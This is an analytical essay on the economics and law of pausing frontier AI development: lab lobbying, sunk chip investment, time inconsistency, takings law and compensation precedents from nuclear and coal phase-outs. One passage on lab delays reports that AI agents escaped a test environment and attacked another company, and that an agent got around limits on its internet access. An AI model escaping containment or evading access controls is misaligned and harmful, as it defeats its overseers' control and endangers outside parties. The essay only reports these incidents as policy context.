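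Another explanation is that regulation would hurt competitors more. Suppose testing and audits cost every lab $50 million a year. That would be less than 0.1 percent of Anthropic's revenue at October's rate, but half that of a startup earning $100 million. But the startup would avoid the cost if the rules applied only to the most capable models. Amodei's proposed waiting period would burden the leading labs most, because it starts when a lab trains a significantly more capable model. Limits on capability would also give companies such as Meta time to catch up. The desire to hurt rivals therefore explains the requests for audits better than the requests for speed limits.

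A slowdown could also make all the labs richer. As in the earlier example of four companies competing for one market, they would all gain if they all spent less, but none would want to cut spending alone. A law could make them all cut at once. Rivals who agreed to slow down might break antitrust law, which gives them another reason to ask Congress for a law. But this explanation works only if the law reduces spending, and neither lab has proposed a direct limit on buying chips.

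That omission suggests another explanation, that the labs chose limits they could afford. Both the waiting period and the capability limits would leave most of a lab's chips in use. Amodei calls a full pause undesirable, and it would also be the most expensive option for Anthropic. A company that fears a ban may support a milder law to prevent it, and by November 30 a bill to pause advanced AI development was before Congress. But Amodei first called for a slowdown before the Democrats won Congress, so the election can't have prompted it.

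More than one of these explanations can be true. A lab could ask for limits because it sincerely fears AI, but avoid asking for the most expensive ones because of its contracts. The proposals fit this explanation well, but they would also fit if Amodei simply thinks targeted rules are safer and more practical than a pause.

### What would show that exposure causes lobbying

The record shows that companies with a lot to lose lobby heavily, but not that they do so because of what they could lose. Andreessen Horowitz opposes most AI regulation, and its founders might do so even if they had no money in AI. Supporters of preemption argued that regulation would help China, and Biden administration officials with no AI investments shared that concern. Companies in most industries dislike regulation, including those that own very little.

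OpenAI's history suggests that exposure to losses doesn't fully explain a company's lobbying. It turned against California's safety bill in August 2024, five months before it announced Stargate and its largest computing commitments. Its new data centers can't have caused that change, although it may already have been planning them.

Comparing different rules would help, because each motive predicts a different pattern.

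| Main motive | Pause on training | Building moratorium | Limits on chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting chip sales | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |
| Protecting data centers that already run | Oppose | Support | Little reason to object |
| Beating China | Oppose unless China also stops | Oppose | Support |
| Dislike of regulation | Oppose | Oppose | Oppose |

Nvidia's positions fit the first and last rows equally well. A company that owned only data centers already in operation would be more informative. If it quietly welcomed a moratorium on building new ones, neither ideology nor rivalry with China could explain its position.

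Researchers have already used a more precise method on climate policy. In 2009, the House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill to limit greenhouse gas emissions, but the bill later failed in the Senate. In *Political lobbying and climate policy*, Meng explains how he and Ashwin Rode identified the companies that would win or lose from it. They used a market in which people bet on whether the bill would become law. If a company's shares tended to fall when the odds rose, investors expected the bill to hurt that company. The researchers then compared these expected gains and losses with each company's lobbying spending.

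Companies with more to gain or lose from the Waxman–Markey climate bill spent more on lobbying, according to EPIC's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. The expected winners outspent the expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective. Overall, lobbying reduced the bill's estimated chance of passing from 55 to 42 percent.

The same method could work for the SAFE AI Act if enough people bet on whether it will pass. If companies with larger expected losses lobbied more, a general dislike of regulation would be a poor explanation. But labs have no public share price until they list on a stock exchange, and other news can move share prices at the same time, as it did in September and November. Another obstacle is that federal disclosures list the bills a company lobbied on, but not which side it took or how much it spent on each.

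Contracts could also be used to test whether exposure drives lobbying. If it does, a lab should fight limits on training harder after signing a long contract that it can't leave. Its lobbying should change much less after it signs one that it can leave at short notice, like Anthropic's first SpaceX agreements. Researchers could compare the dates of contracts with the labs' letters and testimony to Congress.

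Anthropic's and OpenAI's responses to the SAFE AI Act's power to limit computing for frontier development may soon provide some evidence of whether the risk of loss shapes their lobbying. If they supported that power despite their contracts, it would be strong evidence that they care more about safety than about their potential losses. If they supported the rest of the bill but lobbied to remove that power, their contracts would be an obvious possible explanation, though they might also have good technical objections to limiting computing.

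## Why large sunk investments make a promised pause harder to believe

Large investments can prevent a pause even if nobody lobbies against it. Suppose a government promises to stop AI development if a serious danger appears. By then, companies may have built so much that stopping would cause larger losses than the government is willing to accept. Investors who expect this will doubt the promise and build more, which makes the losses from stopping even larger. This is an example of time inconsistency, where a promise that was best when made is no longer best when the time comes to keep it.

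### Houses on a flood plain

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated the problem with a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. If people were sure that the government would never protect the plain with dams, they would stay away. But once the houses exist, letting them flood costs more than a dam, so the government builds one. People expect this, so they build there, and taxpayers pay for a dam that would otherwise have been unnecessary.

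In simplified form, let *x* be what people build, $\pi$ the policy the government later carries out, and *S* the well-being of society. What people build depends on the policy they expect, so the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \pi}+\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}\frac{dx}{d\pi}=0$$

A government that decides after people have built takes *x* as fixed, so it ignores the second term and sets $\partial S/\partial \pi = 0$. This usually leads to a worse result. As Kydland and Prescott stress, such a government isn't shortsighted. It may understand the economy perfectly and consider every future effect of its choice, but it can no longer influence what people built.

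A law against building on the flood plain would solve the problem. So would a rule that leaves policymakers no discretion, such as "no flood relief, period," an example from the St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*. A promise to pause if danger appears is a different kind of rule because the response depends on the circumstances. Someone has to judge whether the danger has appeared, and that person will know how much a pause would cost.

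### A promise to pause, in numbers

Suppose a government promises to pause AI development if it turns out to be dangerous, and everyone thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it will. Investors then decide which projects to build. Without a pause, strong projects would bring in $1.60 for every dollar invested, and weak projects would bring in $1.10. Each group would cost $2 trillion. After a pause, any project would bring in only 60 cents per dollar, from whatever other work it could do. All figures are in today's money, after running costs.

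The strong projects are worth building whether or not investors believe the government's promise, because they would bring in $1.10 on average even if every danger led to a pause. The weak projects would bring in only 85 cents in that case, so they are worth building only if investors think the government is less than 40 percent likely to keep its promise.

Now suppose that danger appears, and that a pause would prevent $2.8 trillion of harm.

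| | Investors trust the promise | Investors doubt the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Amount invested | $2 trillion | $4 trillion |
| Income lost in a pause | $2 trillion | $3 trillion |
| Harm prevented by a pause | $2.8 trillion | $2.8 trillion |
| What the government does | Pauses | Continues |
| Society's expected gain, before anyone knows about the danger | $0.2 trillion | Zero |

Investors' beliefs about a promised pause are self-fulfilling. If they trust the promise, they build little, and the government can keep it without stranding much investment. If they doubt it, they build so much that the government breaks it, even if it was sincere. King (2006), in *Discretionary Policy and Multiple Equilibria*, found the same two outcomes when people choose whether to live on a flood plain. No single resident can change the government's decision about flood protection, so each has to guess where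 everyone else will live.

King also found that the bad outcome disappears if the plain has only one possible resident. That person would pay for the whole dam through taxes, so they would have no reason to make the government build it. This doesn't carry over to AI, because most of the harm would fall on other people. If one company owned all the projects in the example, it could build only the strong ones, accept the possible pause and expect to gain $0.2 trillion. If it built the weak ones too, it would make a pause too expensive and gain $1.4 trillion for certain. It would skip the weak projects only if it expected to bear more than about 86 percent of the harm itself. The real industry is between a single owner and many small ones, with a few companies that are each large enough to affect the government's decision.

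### Money already spent and costs still to come

In deciding whether to pause AI development, the government counts the $3 trillion of future income that a pause would eliminate, but not the $4 trillion that investors spent. That money is gone whether or not development continues. If the chips were about to wear out anyway, a pause would cost their owners little, however much they had paid.

A pause would also cause some owners to default on their loans, which would hurt lenders and could make it harder for other businesses to borrow. Owners would be angry and could sue the government or fund its opponents. Their anger may do little harm to society, but officials could lose the next election because of it. If officials counted the defaults and anger as another $0.9 trillion in costs, a pause would cost $2.9 trillion and prevent $2.8 trillion of harm, so they would break their promise even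 if investors had trusted it.

The owners' loss is larger than the loss to society, because customers get cheaper computing when the owners move chips to other work. But Olson's theory suggests that officials will hear much more from the owners than from the customers.

Chips' short lives also help limit the cost of a pause. In the earlier five-year example, a chip earns about three-quarters of its value in its first two years, so if companies stopped ordering chips today, a pause two years from now would cost much less. But while orders keep growing, most of the world's chips remain fairly new.

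### Lessons from climate policy

Governments have made similar promises about carbon emissions, and economists have studied whether investors should believe them. *All or nothing* (Kalkuhl, Steckel and Edenhofer, 2020) models a government that announces a carbon tax and is then tempted to abandon it because of lobbying or a desire for tax revenue. Investors foresee this, so the only credible policies are no carbon tax and a tax so high that nobody invests in fossil fuels. Neither strands assets, because investors build and keep their income under the first policy and never build under the second.

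Which policy wins depends on the lobbying power of people who own land and fossil resources, but not on the lobbying power of energy companies or the government's need for revenue. One possible reason is that an energy company can decide not to build a power plant, while the owner of a coal deposit is stuck with it. AI has few equivalents of a coal deposit, though land with a grid connection comes close.

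If the result applies to AI, investors won't go on half believing a promised pause. They will end up building as if a pause will never come or as if it certainly will. Spending in 2026 looks much more like the first case. But Kalkuhl and colleagues assume that investors predict policy correctly, and nobody can do that for AI. Investors could therefore build as if no pause were coming and then face one, which would strand their assets.

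*The Risk of Policy Tipping and Stranded Carbon Assets* (2019) finds that when a government gives up on a climate policy, fossil fuel companies immediately rise in market value and invest more in exploration. The same could happen if a government withdrew a promise to pause AI, which would make reinstating the pause later more expensive. In a survey of the research, summarized by the Berlin School of Economics, von Dulong and colleagues warn that owners of threatened assets obstruct strict climate policies, and that their losses could be large enough to threaten financial stability. Fear of a financial crisis would give a government another reason to break its promise to pause AI.

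### If investors expect a rescue

The problem gets worse if investors expect the government to cover part of their losses. In the example, suppose they expect this support to raise a paused project's income from 60 to 95 cents per dollar invested. Weak projects would then bring in at least $1.02 per dollar on average, even if the government were certain to pause when danger appeared, so investors would build them whether or not they trusted the promise.

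A pause would still eliminate $3 trillion of income, because the rescue only moves some of the loss to taxpayers. The government would therefore never pause, and the good outcome in the table would no longer be possible. Investors' expectation of a rescue is enough to cause this damage, even though the government would never have to pay for one.

In November 2025, OpenAI's Sarah Friar suggested at a *Wall Street Journal* conference that a federal guarantee could help finance AI chips. After an outcry, she said OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop. Sam Altman added that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers shouldn't bail out companies that make bad decisions. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, promised "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the United States had at least five major frontier labs, so if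 one failed, others would replace it.

That promise is also time-inconsistent, because a pause or a collapse in demand would hit all the labs at once and force the government to choose between a rescue and widespread defaults. The promise is easy to keep if one lab fails because of its own mistakes, since its rivals can take over its customers and chips. Governments have faced the same choice with banks, and Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives bank regulation as one of its main examples of time inconsistency.

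Investors also have some reason to expect help, because the government already supports parts of the buildout. In August 2025, it agreed to take a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel. In November, it lent $1 billion to restart a Three Mile Island nuclear reactor whose power Microsoft has agreed to buy. OpenAI had asked the White House in October to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers.

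The AI Now Institute argued before these events that AI companies had positioned themselves to be too big to fail. It compared public support for AI to the bailouts of banks and carmakers, but considered AI more speculative and its value to the public unproven. But none of this support is a promise to compensate owners after a pause. A subsidy can also encourage building by making projects cheaper, even if no one expects a rescue.

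### What the labs' own delays cost

No government has yet had to decide whether to keep a promise to pause. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which both delayed some of their own work in 2026.

| Lab | What it stopped or plans to limit | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from late July | Training | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and running its most capable models | 11 days |
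| Anthropic, from November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic, future models | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days after training each model |

OpenAI's two training pauses followed security failures. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) reports that the July pause came after AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked another company. On September 20, an agent again got around limits on its internet access, and OpenAI stopped training until it had fixed the gap and tested the repair. It resumed on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

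Constantin reports that OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", but outsiders can only guess how large it was. The pause lasted eleven days, or 3 percent of a year, and OpenAI could keep serving customers with its older models. The two pauses show that a lab will stop for a specific problem it thinks it can fix quickly, but not what it would do if the problem had no known solution.

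Anthropic's delay is different because no incident prompted it. Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it acts as intended) and the security of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model). Anthropic may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

Any idle chips probably cost Anthropic little. Suppose it had reserved 84,000 H100s for the training run, enough for 10^26 operations in about four weeks. Leaving them all idle for six weeks would have wasted about $280 million at September's rental price, or 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue over six weeks at October's rate. The next model may need far more chips, but Anthropic could use them for other research or to serve customers in the meantime.

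Lost time could matter more. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, expects a much smaller effect on AI progress. Using its model, the group estimates that dangerous capabilities will arrive only two or three days later, because Anthropic's other research continues (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. Both views could be right, since Anthropic could lose weeks of sales from one model while barely slowing the field.

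A commenter on StanislavKrym's post questioned whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving researchers to safety work, which is harder to fake. Nolan reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Reassigning them may well be a bigger sacrifice than the delay itself.

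Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher after the announcement and closed up more than 15 percent. But 金融界's *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026) reports that investors also expected the company to announce an important result in cryptography, so the rise doesn't show that they welcomed the delay, although they evidently didn't think it would be a disaster.

Anthropic could also afford to wait. Its share offering 11 days earlier had raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), more than its commitments for the following year. A long stop would be much harder to afford, because from late 2027 its commitments average far more each year than it was earning in October.

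The 14-day waiting period could slow AI more than the six-week delay. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the waiting period throughout the time when AI is speeding up its own development, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the whole industry, AI research automation would be delayed by about two months and white-collar automation by about three and a half to five months. All these estimates are very uncertain.

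So far, the waiting period is mostly a promise. If a rival releases a better model while Anthropic is waiting, Anthropic could gain by ending the wait early, and nobody could force it to continue. The wait would then become a small but useful test of time inconsistency.

The delays are good evidence that labs will accept short, cheap interruptions, but only weak evidence that they would accept a stop of a year or more, which would threaten the revenue they need to pay their bills.

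### Whether a pause is feasible

Amodei rejects a pause, believing that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that it couldn't be built safely, Amodei writes, "we would stop". Altman and Brockman have made a similar commitment for OpenAI, saying they would rather it never build superintelligence than give up human control. But OpenAI also considers it imperative to keep building smarter AI for now. Both promises have the same weakness as the government's promise in the example. They require no sacrifice today, and the companies would have to keep them when they had much more to lose.

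Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious about an agreement to slow down. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American labs would resume, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so limits in one country won't be enough. The AI Futures Project accepts in *How to pace the US frontier* that domestic rules may still be a good place to start.

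In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who care only about preventing a catastrophe should oppose a pause. Leicht thinks Congress is unlikely to pass one, and expects that if it did, it would pass the popular parts first, such as a ban on data centers, and put off the difficult international treaty. Money, chips and researchers would then move to other countries, and a single country that refused to join could become the new center of AI development. Leicht would rather start with transparency and whistleblower protections, then add independent audits, and finally write narrow rules for the problems the audits find.

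Leicht thinks the current arrangement, with several private companies in democracies leading AI, is unusually fortunate and depends on investments continuing to pay off. If today's investors lose heavily, others with different aims might take their place. This is a reason to avoid stranding assets even for people with no sympathy for the owners.

All three positions depend more on rivalry with other countries than on money already invested. The example suggests why. Suppose investors have trusted the promise, so investment is low and a pause would cost $2 trillion. To be worth that cost, the pause would have to prevent at least 71 percent of the $2.8 trillion of harm. If rivals abroad would cause half of the harm anyway, it would prevent only $1.4 trillion. Rivalry can therefore make a promise to pause unbelievable even when investment is low. If the rivals joined the pause and each side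 could check that the others were complying, the size of the investment would again decide the outcome.

Disagreement about the danger may matter even more. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and a pause would certainly prevent it. A government that would lose $2 trillion of income by pausing should do so if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above 2 percent. If it would lose $3 trillion, the threshold would be 3 percent. Experts' estimates of the danger differ by far more than one percentage point. Extra investment would change the decision only if officials' estimates were close to the threshold, but it would also give owners more reason to dispute those estimates.

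The threshold could change as spending grows. If a pause would cost $20 trillion, as in McCluskey's stock market forecast, the threshold would be 20 percent. Much of the $20 trillion is growth that investors expect in the 2030s, so expected income can make a promised pause hard to believe even before companies have built the data centers to earn it.

### Idle chips and visible sites

A government also has to keep a pause going after it starts. At the rents assumed earlier for new chips, the owner of a locked campus of 84,000 chips would lose about $11 million of income a day and would press for an end to the pause. A government that ended it could have the chips running again quickly. If the government had destroyed the chips instead, a later government would have to wait for new ones.

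Letting owners use their chips for inference during a pause would reduce their losses and their anger. But the chips could still be used for training, so the pause would be easy to break. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, not just whether they were on.

The same chips can also become more dangerous during a pause if research continues. If the computing needed for a given level of capability kept falling by a factor of three each year, the chips could do nine times as much useful training after two years. A country that then broke the pause could make up for lost time very quickly.

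Large data centers do make a pause easier to enforce in one respect, because they are hard to hide. Utilities know where their biggest customers are. A few companies own much of the world's AI computing, so a regulator could start with a short list of owners. Leicht also sees an advantage in advanced AI's dependence on large companies and infrastructure that governments can track. Rival governments could find one another's biggest sites from satellite images, though they would need access to the chips or their records to know what the chips were being used for.

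But more building also means more chips to track. Van Nieuwerburgh's forecast of 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032 would mean about 77 million chips, at the density of the representative campus. If one in a thousand went missing, that would be about 77,000 chips, nearly enough to fill that campus. Inspectors could easily find the big sites and still miss enough chips to train a powerful model.

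## Ways to limit or share the loss before a pause

A promised pause would be easier to believe if chip owners and their lenders stood to lose less from it. Governments can reduce the loss by choosing when and how a rule takes effect. They can also shift part of the loss to taxpayers, customers, suppliers or insurers. This doesn't reduce the total, but it may prevent defaults and ease the pressure to abandon the pause.

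### Notice, triggers and phasing

Suppose Congress passes a ban on all use of AI chips the day after a company opens a new data center. The table shows how much of the data center's value the company would lose with different amounts of notice before the ban takes effect. The chip is the one in the five-year example, and the building would have earned the same amount every year for 20 years. Neither has any other use.

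| Notice before the ban | Share of the chip's value lost | Share of the building's value lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One year | 53% | 89% |
| Two years | 26% | 80% |
| Three years | 11% | 71% |

Advance notice of a pause costs taxpayers nothing and gives companies a reason to stop ordering chips. It helps data center owners much less, because they need the warning before construction starts. Labs may also rush to finish their biggest training runs before the deadline, and a three-year notice period is far too long if a danger has already appeared.

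A law could instead set the trigger for a pause in advance, such as a model passing a test of whether it can automate AI research. Investors could then follow the test results and judge the risk. A fixed trigger would also reduce time inconsistency, because officials would have less discretion to decide against a pause when the time came, though Congress could still repeal the law. But labs would have a reason to avoid the test or to train models that score just below the threshold, and a danger that nobody foresaw wouldn't trigger a pause.

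Phasing in a limit gives demand time to grow. In the earlier example, demand growing 60 percent a year took about 13 months to absorb the chips displaced from training. If the government spread the limit over those 13 months and no new chips arrived, rents could stay near their old level. The public would bear the risk of whatever labs trained in the meantime, so it would make sense to restrict the largest runs first.

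When a pause has to start suddenly, permitting inference limits the loss most. The value of a one-year-old chip fell from $44,000 to $9,000 under a two-year lock, but to between $12,000 and $38,000 if the chip could switch to inference. In the inference case, the loss was spread across all chip owners. Exempting inference encourages owners to buy chips that can do both training and inference. The exemption stops working once the models already running can do dangerous research on their own.

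### When American law would require payment

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. If officials seized a data center to run it themselves, they would owe its market value. Rules that only restrict how owners use their chips are harder to challenge. Courts usually judge such rules by three factors from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978), in which the Supreme Court let the city block an office tower above Grand Central Terminal without paying the owner. The factors are how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and the character of the government's action. A rule that restricts a whole industry to protect the public is easier to defend than one that singles out a few owners.

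A limit on training probably wouldn't require the government to compensate chip owners, because they could still rent their chips out for inference. With an elasticity of 1.5, the limit in the earlier example cost the owner at most about half the chip's value. The Supreme Court has upheld rules that cost owners far more. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), a brickmaker said that a Los Angeles ban had reduced the value of his land from $800,000 to $60,000, and he received no compensation. Investors would also struggle to argue that a pause surprised them, though they could reply that the president had ordered faster data center permits in July 2025.

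A ban on using the chips at all would give owners a stronger case, though they could still lose. During the Second World War, the government closed gold mines to free up workers and equipment for more urgent mining. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to compensate the owners. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) requires payment for most rules that make land worthless, but the Court suggested that owners of movable commercial property should expect that new rules might make it worthless. Developers would also have trouble challenging a building moratorium. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Court held that a 32-month halt to construction around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

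Owners would be much safer with a signed contract promising compensation than with the same promise in a statute, because the government would find the contract harder to escape. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its agreements with savings banks, even though it broke them by changing the law.

Foreign investors can sometimes use treaties instead. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *A Battle on Two Fronts* (2021) describes how the Swedish utility Vattenfall challenged Germany's nuclear phase-out in the country's constitutional court and in international arbitration. Vattenfall relied on the Energy Charter Treaty, which the United States never joined. American trade agreements with South Korea and Singapore allow similar claims, but the United States has no such agreement with Japan or the United Arab Emirates, two important sources of money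 for AI.

Even investors protected by a treaty could easily lose a claim for compensation. In *Methanex v. United States* (2005), a tribunal rejected a Canadian company's claim over California's ban on a gasoline additive. It reasoned that a nondiscriminatory rule for a public purpose generally isn't expropriation unless the government had specifically promised the investor that it wouldn't make such a rule. Treaty claims are therefore a bigger risk for governments that use such promises to attract foreign-owned data centers.

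### What governments have paid before

The law probably would not require compensation for most kinds of pause, so paying it would be a political choice. Governments have often chosen to pay when they changed the rules for power plants.

In 2002, Germany gave each nuclear plant a fixed amount of electricity to generate before closing. In December 2010, a new government raised those amounts, extending the plants' lives by an average of 12 years. The government changed its mind after the Fukushima disaster three months later, and in 2011 parliament cancelled the extension and set a closing date for every plant.

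According to *The Thirteenth Amendment to the Atomic Energy Act* (2016), the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its judgment, this was not an expropriation because the state hadn't acquired the plants. The government owed the companies nothing for the cancelled extension, which they had done nothing to earn. But it had to make up for two losses in some way. One was the electricity from the 2002 allowance that two companies would no longer have time to generate. The other was money companies had invested between December 8, 2010, when parliament approved the extension, and March 16, 2011, when the environment ministry announced a moratorium. The court reasoned that the government had encouraged those investments.

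In 2021, the German government agreed to pay energy companies €2.428 billion in compensation for the nuclear phaseout, according to its *Compensation for the phaseout of nuclear power*. Vattenfall received €1.425 billion, RWE €880 million, EnBW €80 million and E.ON's nuclear subsidiary €42.5 million. About 95 percent of the total was for electricity the companies could no longer generate, and only about 5 percent was for wasted investments, based on figures in Clean Energy Wire's *German govt decides amended nuclear law*. In return, the companies dropped all their lawsuits, including Vattenfall's arbitration claim, Nuclear Engineering International reports.

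The last reactors closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis. The phase-out had lasted ten years before the settlement, so the payment can't explain why it survived that long. The payment, which taxpayers funded, ended the lawsuits. Critics thought the amount was too high, while the environment ministry said it was much lower than the companies had originally demanded.

Germany agreed on payments to coal plant operators before most of the plants closed. RWE's *European Commission approves compensation for early phase out of coal* (2023) puts RWE's compensation at €2.6 billion, paid in installments until 2030. Another operator, LEAG, can receive up to €1.75 billion. According to World-Energy, about €1.2 billion of that is for the social costs of the exit and for converting old mines, and only about €550 million is for lost earnings, an amount the government can adjust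 as market conditions change.

Other German coal plant operators could bid in auctions for payments to close early. Clean Energy Wire's *German regulator says no new coal operation bans needed* (2026) explains that the auctions ended in 2023 and that the regulator can now force plants to close without compensation. An operator who held out for a better offer therefore risked getting nothing. Sxcoal's *Germany spares mandatory coal shutdowns on voluntary exits* (2026) adds that the regulator must give two and a half years' notice and choose plants by age. A similar auction could work for AI chips, with owners bidding the smallest payment they would accept to lock a training cluster.

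Plant closures have already brought Germany's coal capacity well below the legal target for 2029, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Coal phaseout* (2026). Compensation to plant operators may explain little of this progress. In Clean Energy Wire's *Germany's coal exit quietly progressing, likely completed by 2032*, the researcher Hauke Hermann attributes it to market forces and expects carbon prices to complete the phaseout years before the 2038 deadline. But the payments seem to make the policy harder to reverse. When the Iran war raised energy prices in 2026, some people called for Germany to bring back old coal plants. Clean Energy Wire noted that European competition authorities would probably scrutinize any such change because the coal law had already given operators more than €4 billion in compensation.

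The Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham nuclear plant in the 1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion. Local officials concluded that they couldn't safely evacuate the area in an accident and refused to take part in emergency planning. In 1989, the company agreed to sell the plant to New York State for one dollar. The state let the company recover most of what it had spent by raising electricity rates, so customers paid for a plant that never operated commercially. The closure lasted mainly because the plant's new public owner dismantled the reactor by 1994. A pause that only locks chips would be easier for a later government to reverse.

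When American states opened their electricity markets in the 1990s, many let utilities recover their stranded costs through an extra charge on bills, which customers had to pay even if they switched supplier. Pennsylvania let one utility, PECO, collect $5.26 billion over 12 years, and its competitive market survived. California froze retail prices above the expected cost of power so that utilities could pay off their old plants with the difference. In 2000, wholesale prices rose far above the frozen rates. Pacific Gas and Electric went bankrupt the next year, and California suspended customers' right to choose a supplier. Letting utilities recover their costs helped win their support in both states, but it didn't make up for the flaws in California's market design. The equivalent for AI would be a small charge on cloud computing, so that AI customers rather than taxpayers would compensate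 the owners of idle chips.

### Does promised compensation reward overbuilding?

The main objection to compensation is that it encourages the investments that make a pause expensive, as the expectation of a rescue does. In the earlier example of a promised pause, with a 50 percent chance of danger, weak projects brought in $1.10 per dollar invested if there was no pause and 60 cents if there was one. If the government made up the whole 40-cent loss, investors could no longer lose money on weak projects and would build them all. Compensating investors for all $4 trillion of projects would cost taxpayers $1.6 trillion.

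If the government covered half the loss, a weak project would return 80 cents per dollar invested after a pause, or 95 cents on average if every danger led to a pause. Investors who trusted the government's promise to pause would still avoid the project, but only if they thought the government at least 67 percent likely to keep that promise, up from 40 percent without compensation.

The government could also limit compensation to older assets, since a payment can't encourage a purchase that a company has already made.

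| Design | Effect on new building | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full payment for all assets | Rewards weak projects | Taxpayers bear a huge cost |
| Partial payment for all assets | Rewards weak projects only if investors doubt the pause | Owners lobby for a larger share |
| Payment for assets bought before a cut-off date | No reward after the date | Companies rush to buy before a date announced in advance |
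| Payment for assets bought before a warning | No reward after the warning | Owners dispute what counted as a warning |

The German court treated the moratorium announcement of March 16, 2011, as a warning and protected investments made before it. For AI, a chief executive's essay about danger would be a poor warning, because it isn't an official act and other executives may disagree. A published finding by a government testing center would be clearer. Congress could prevent a rush to invest by setting the cut-off for protection at the day a bill was introduced, before anyone knew whether it would pass.

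A cut-off also has to define what counts as bought. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of commitments, mostly for computing that suppliers haven't yet delivered. If a signed contract were enough, companies could secure years of compensation by signing before the deadline. Counting only delivered equipment would prevent this, but suppliers such as Kinsus, which expand their factories to fill those orders, would get nothing.

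The strongest design would probably combine partial payment with a cut-off date, and cover only costs that owners haven't yet recovered, not lost profits. Such compensation could make a pause more likely. In the earlier example, officials counted defaults and angry owners as $0.9 trillion in costs, and broke their promise by a margin of only $0.1 trillion. Compensation that reduced those costs by slightly more than $0.1 trillion could change their decision, provided they objected less to paying it than to the defaults and anger it prevented. But a promise to pay nothing for newer assets could also be time-inconsistent, because the government would be under great pressure to move the date if most chips in a pause were newer than the cut-off.

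### Turning stranded data centers into a public cloud

Governments could also buy the assets. In *After the AI Crash*, a March paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, Ramzanali (2026) says neoclouds and special-purpose vehicles could go bankrupt in an AI crash and have to sell data centers very cheaply. Congress could authorize national laboratories and state computing centers to buy these data centers and create a public cloud. Researchers could use it through the National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation runs as a pilot.

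Ramzanali opposes bailing out AI companies and warns government bidders not to push up prices. If the government buys at bankruptcy prices, the original owners and lenders will already have borne most of the loss, so the plan gives them little reason to overbuild. Investors would have more reason to overbuild if they came to expect the government to bid on every failed campus.

Even a cheap campus is expensive to run. Under the assumptions in the chip example, the 84,000 chips on the representative 200-megawatt campus would cost about $740 million a year in electricity, space, repairs and staff. Within a few years, the government would also have to replace the computing equipment, which costs $5.6 billion new, or let the public cloud become outdated.

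Ramzanali designed the plan as a response to a market crash, but it could also be useful in a pause. Scientists could run permitted models on chips that labs no longer needed for training, and inspectors could check a government-owned site more easily. A campus bought with public money would have no lenders pressing for a return to training.

But public ownership could create its own interest in keeping the data centers running. The laboratories would have staff and budgets to protect, researchers would come to depend on the computing, and members of Congress would defend sites in their districts. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split up the agency in 1974, after critics argued that promotion had weakened its attention to safety. A public cloud would need an independent regulator and a legal ban on any training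 that the pause forbids. New York avoided the problem by buying the Shoreham nuclear plant in order to close it.

### Protecting lenders

Regulators could require banks and insurers to back chip loans with more of their shareholders' money, which would absorb losses before depositors or policyholders were at risk. In the earlier example, a lender who seized a one-year-old chip after a pause lost $16,000 to $27,000 of the $39,000 it was owed. If a fifth of such loans defaulted, the lender would lose 8 to 14 percent of the total it was owed, and would need at least that much capital to cover the losses on those loans alone.

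Borrowers would pay for this through higher interest rates, which would give neoclouds a reason to borrow less. Minimum-payment power tariffs similarly make developers pay for the risk they create. Officials would also have less reason to fear that a pause would cause a financial crisis. The main danger is that lending would move to private credit funds, which bank capital rules don't cover.

### Which hedges exist

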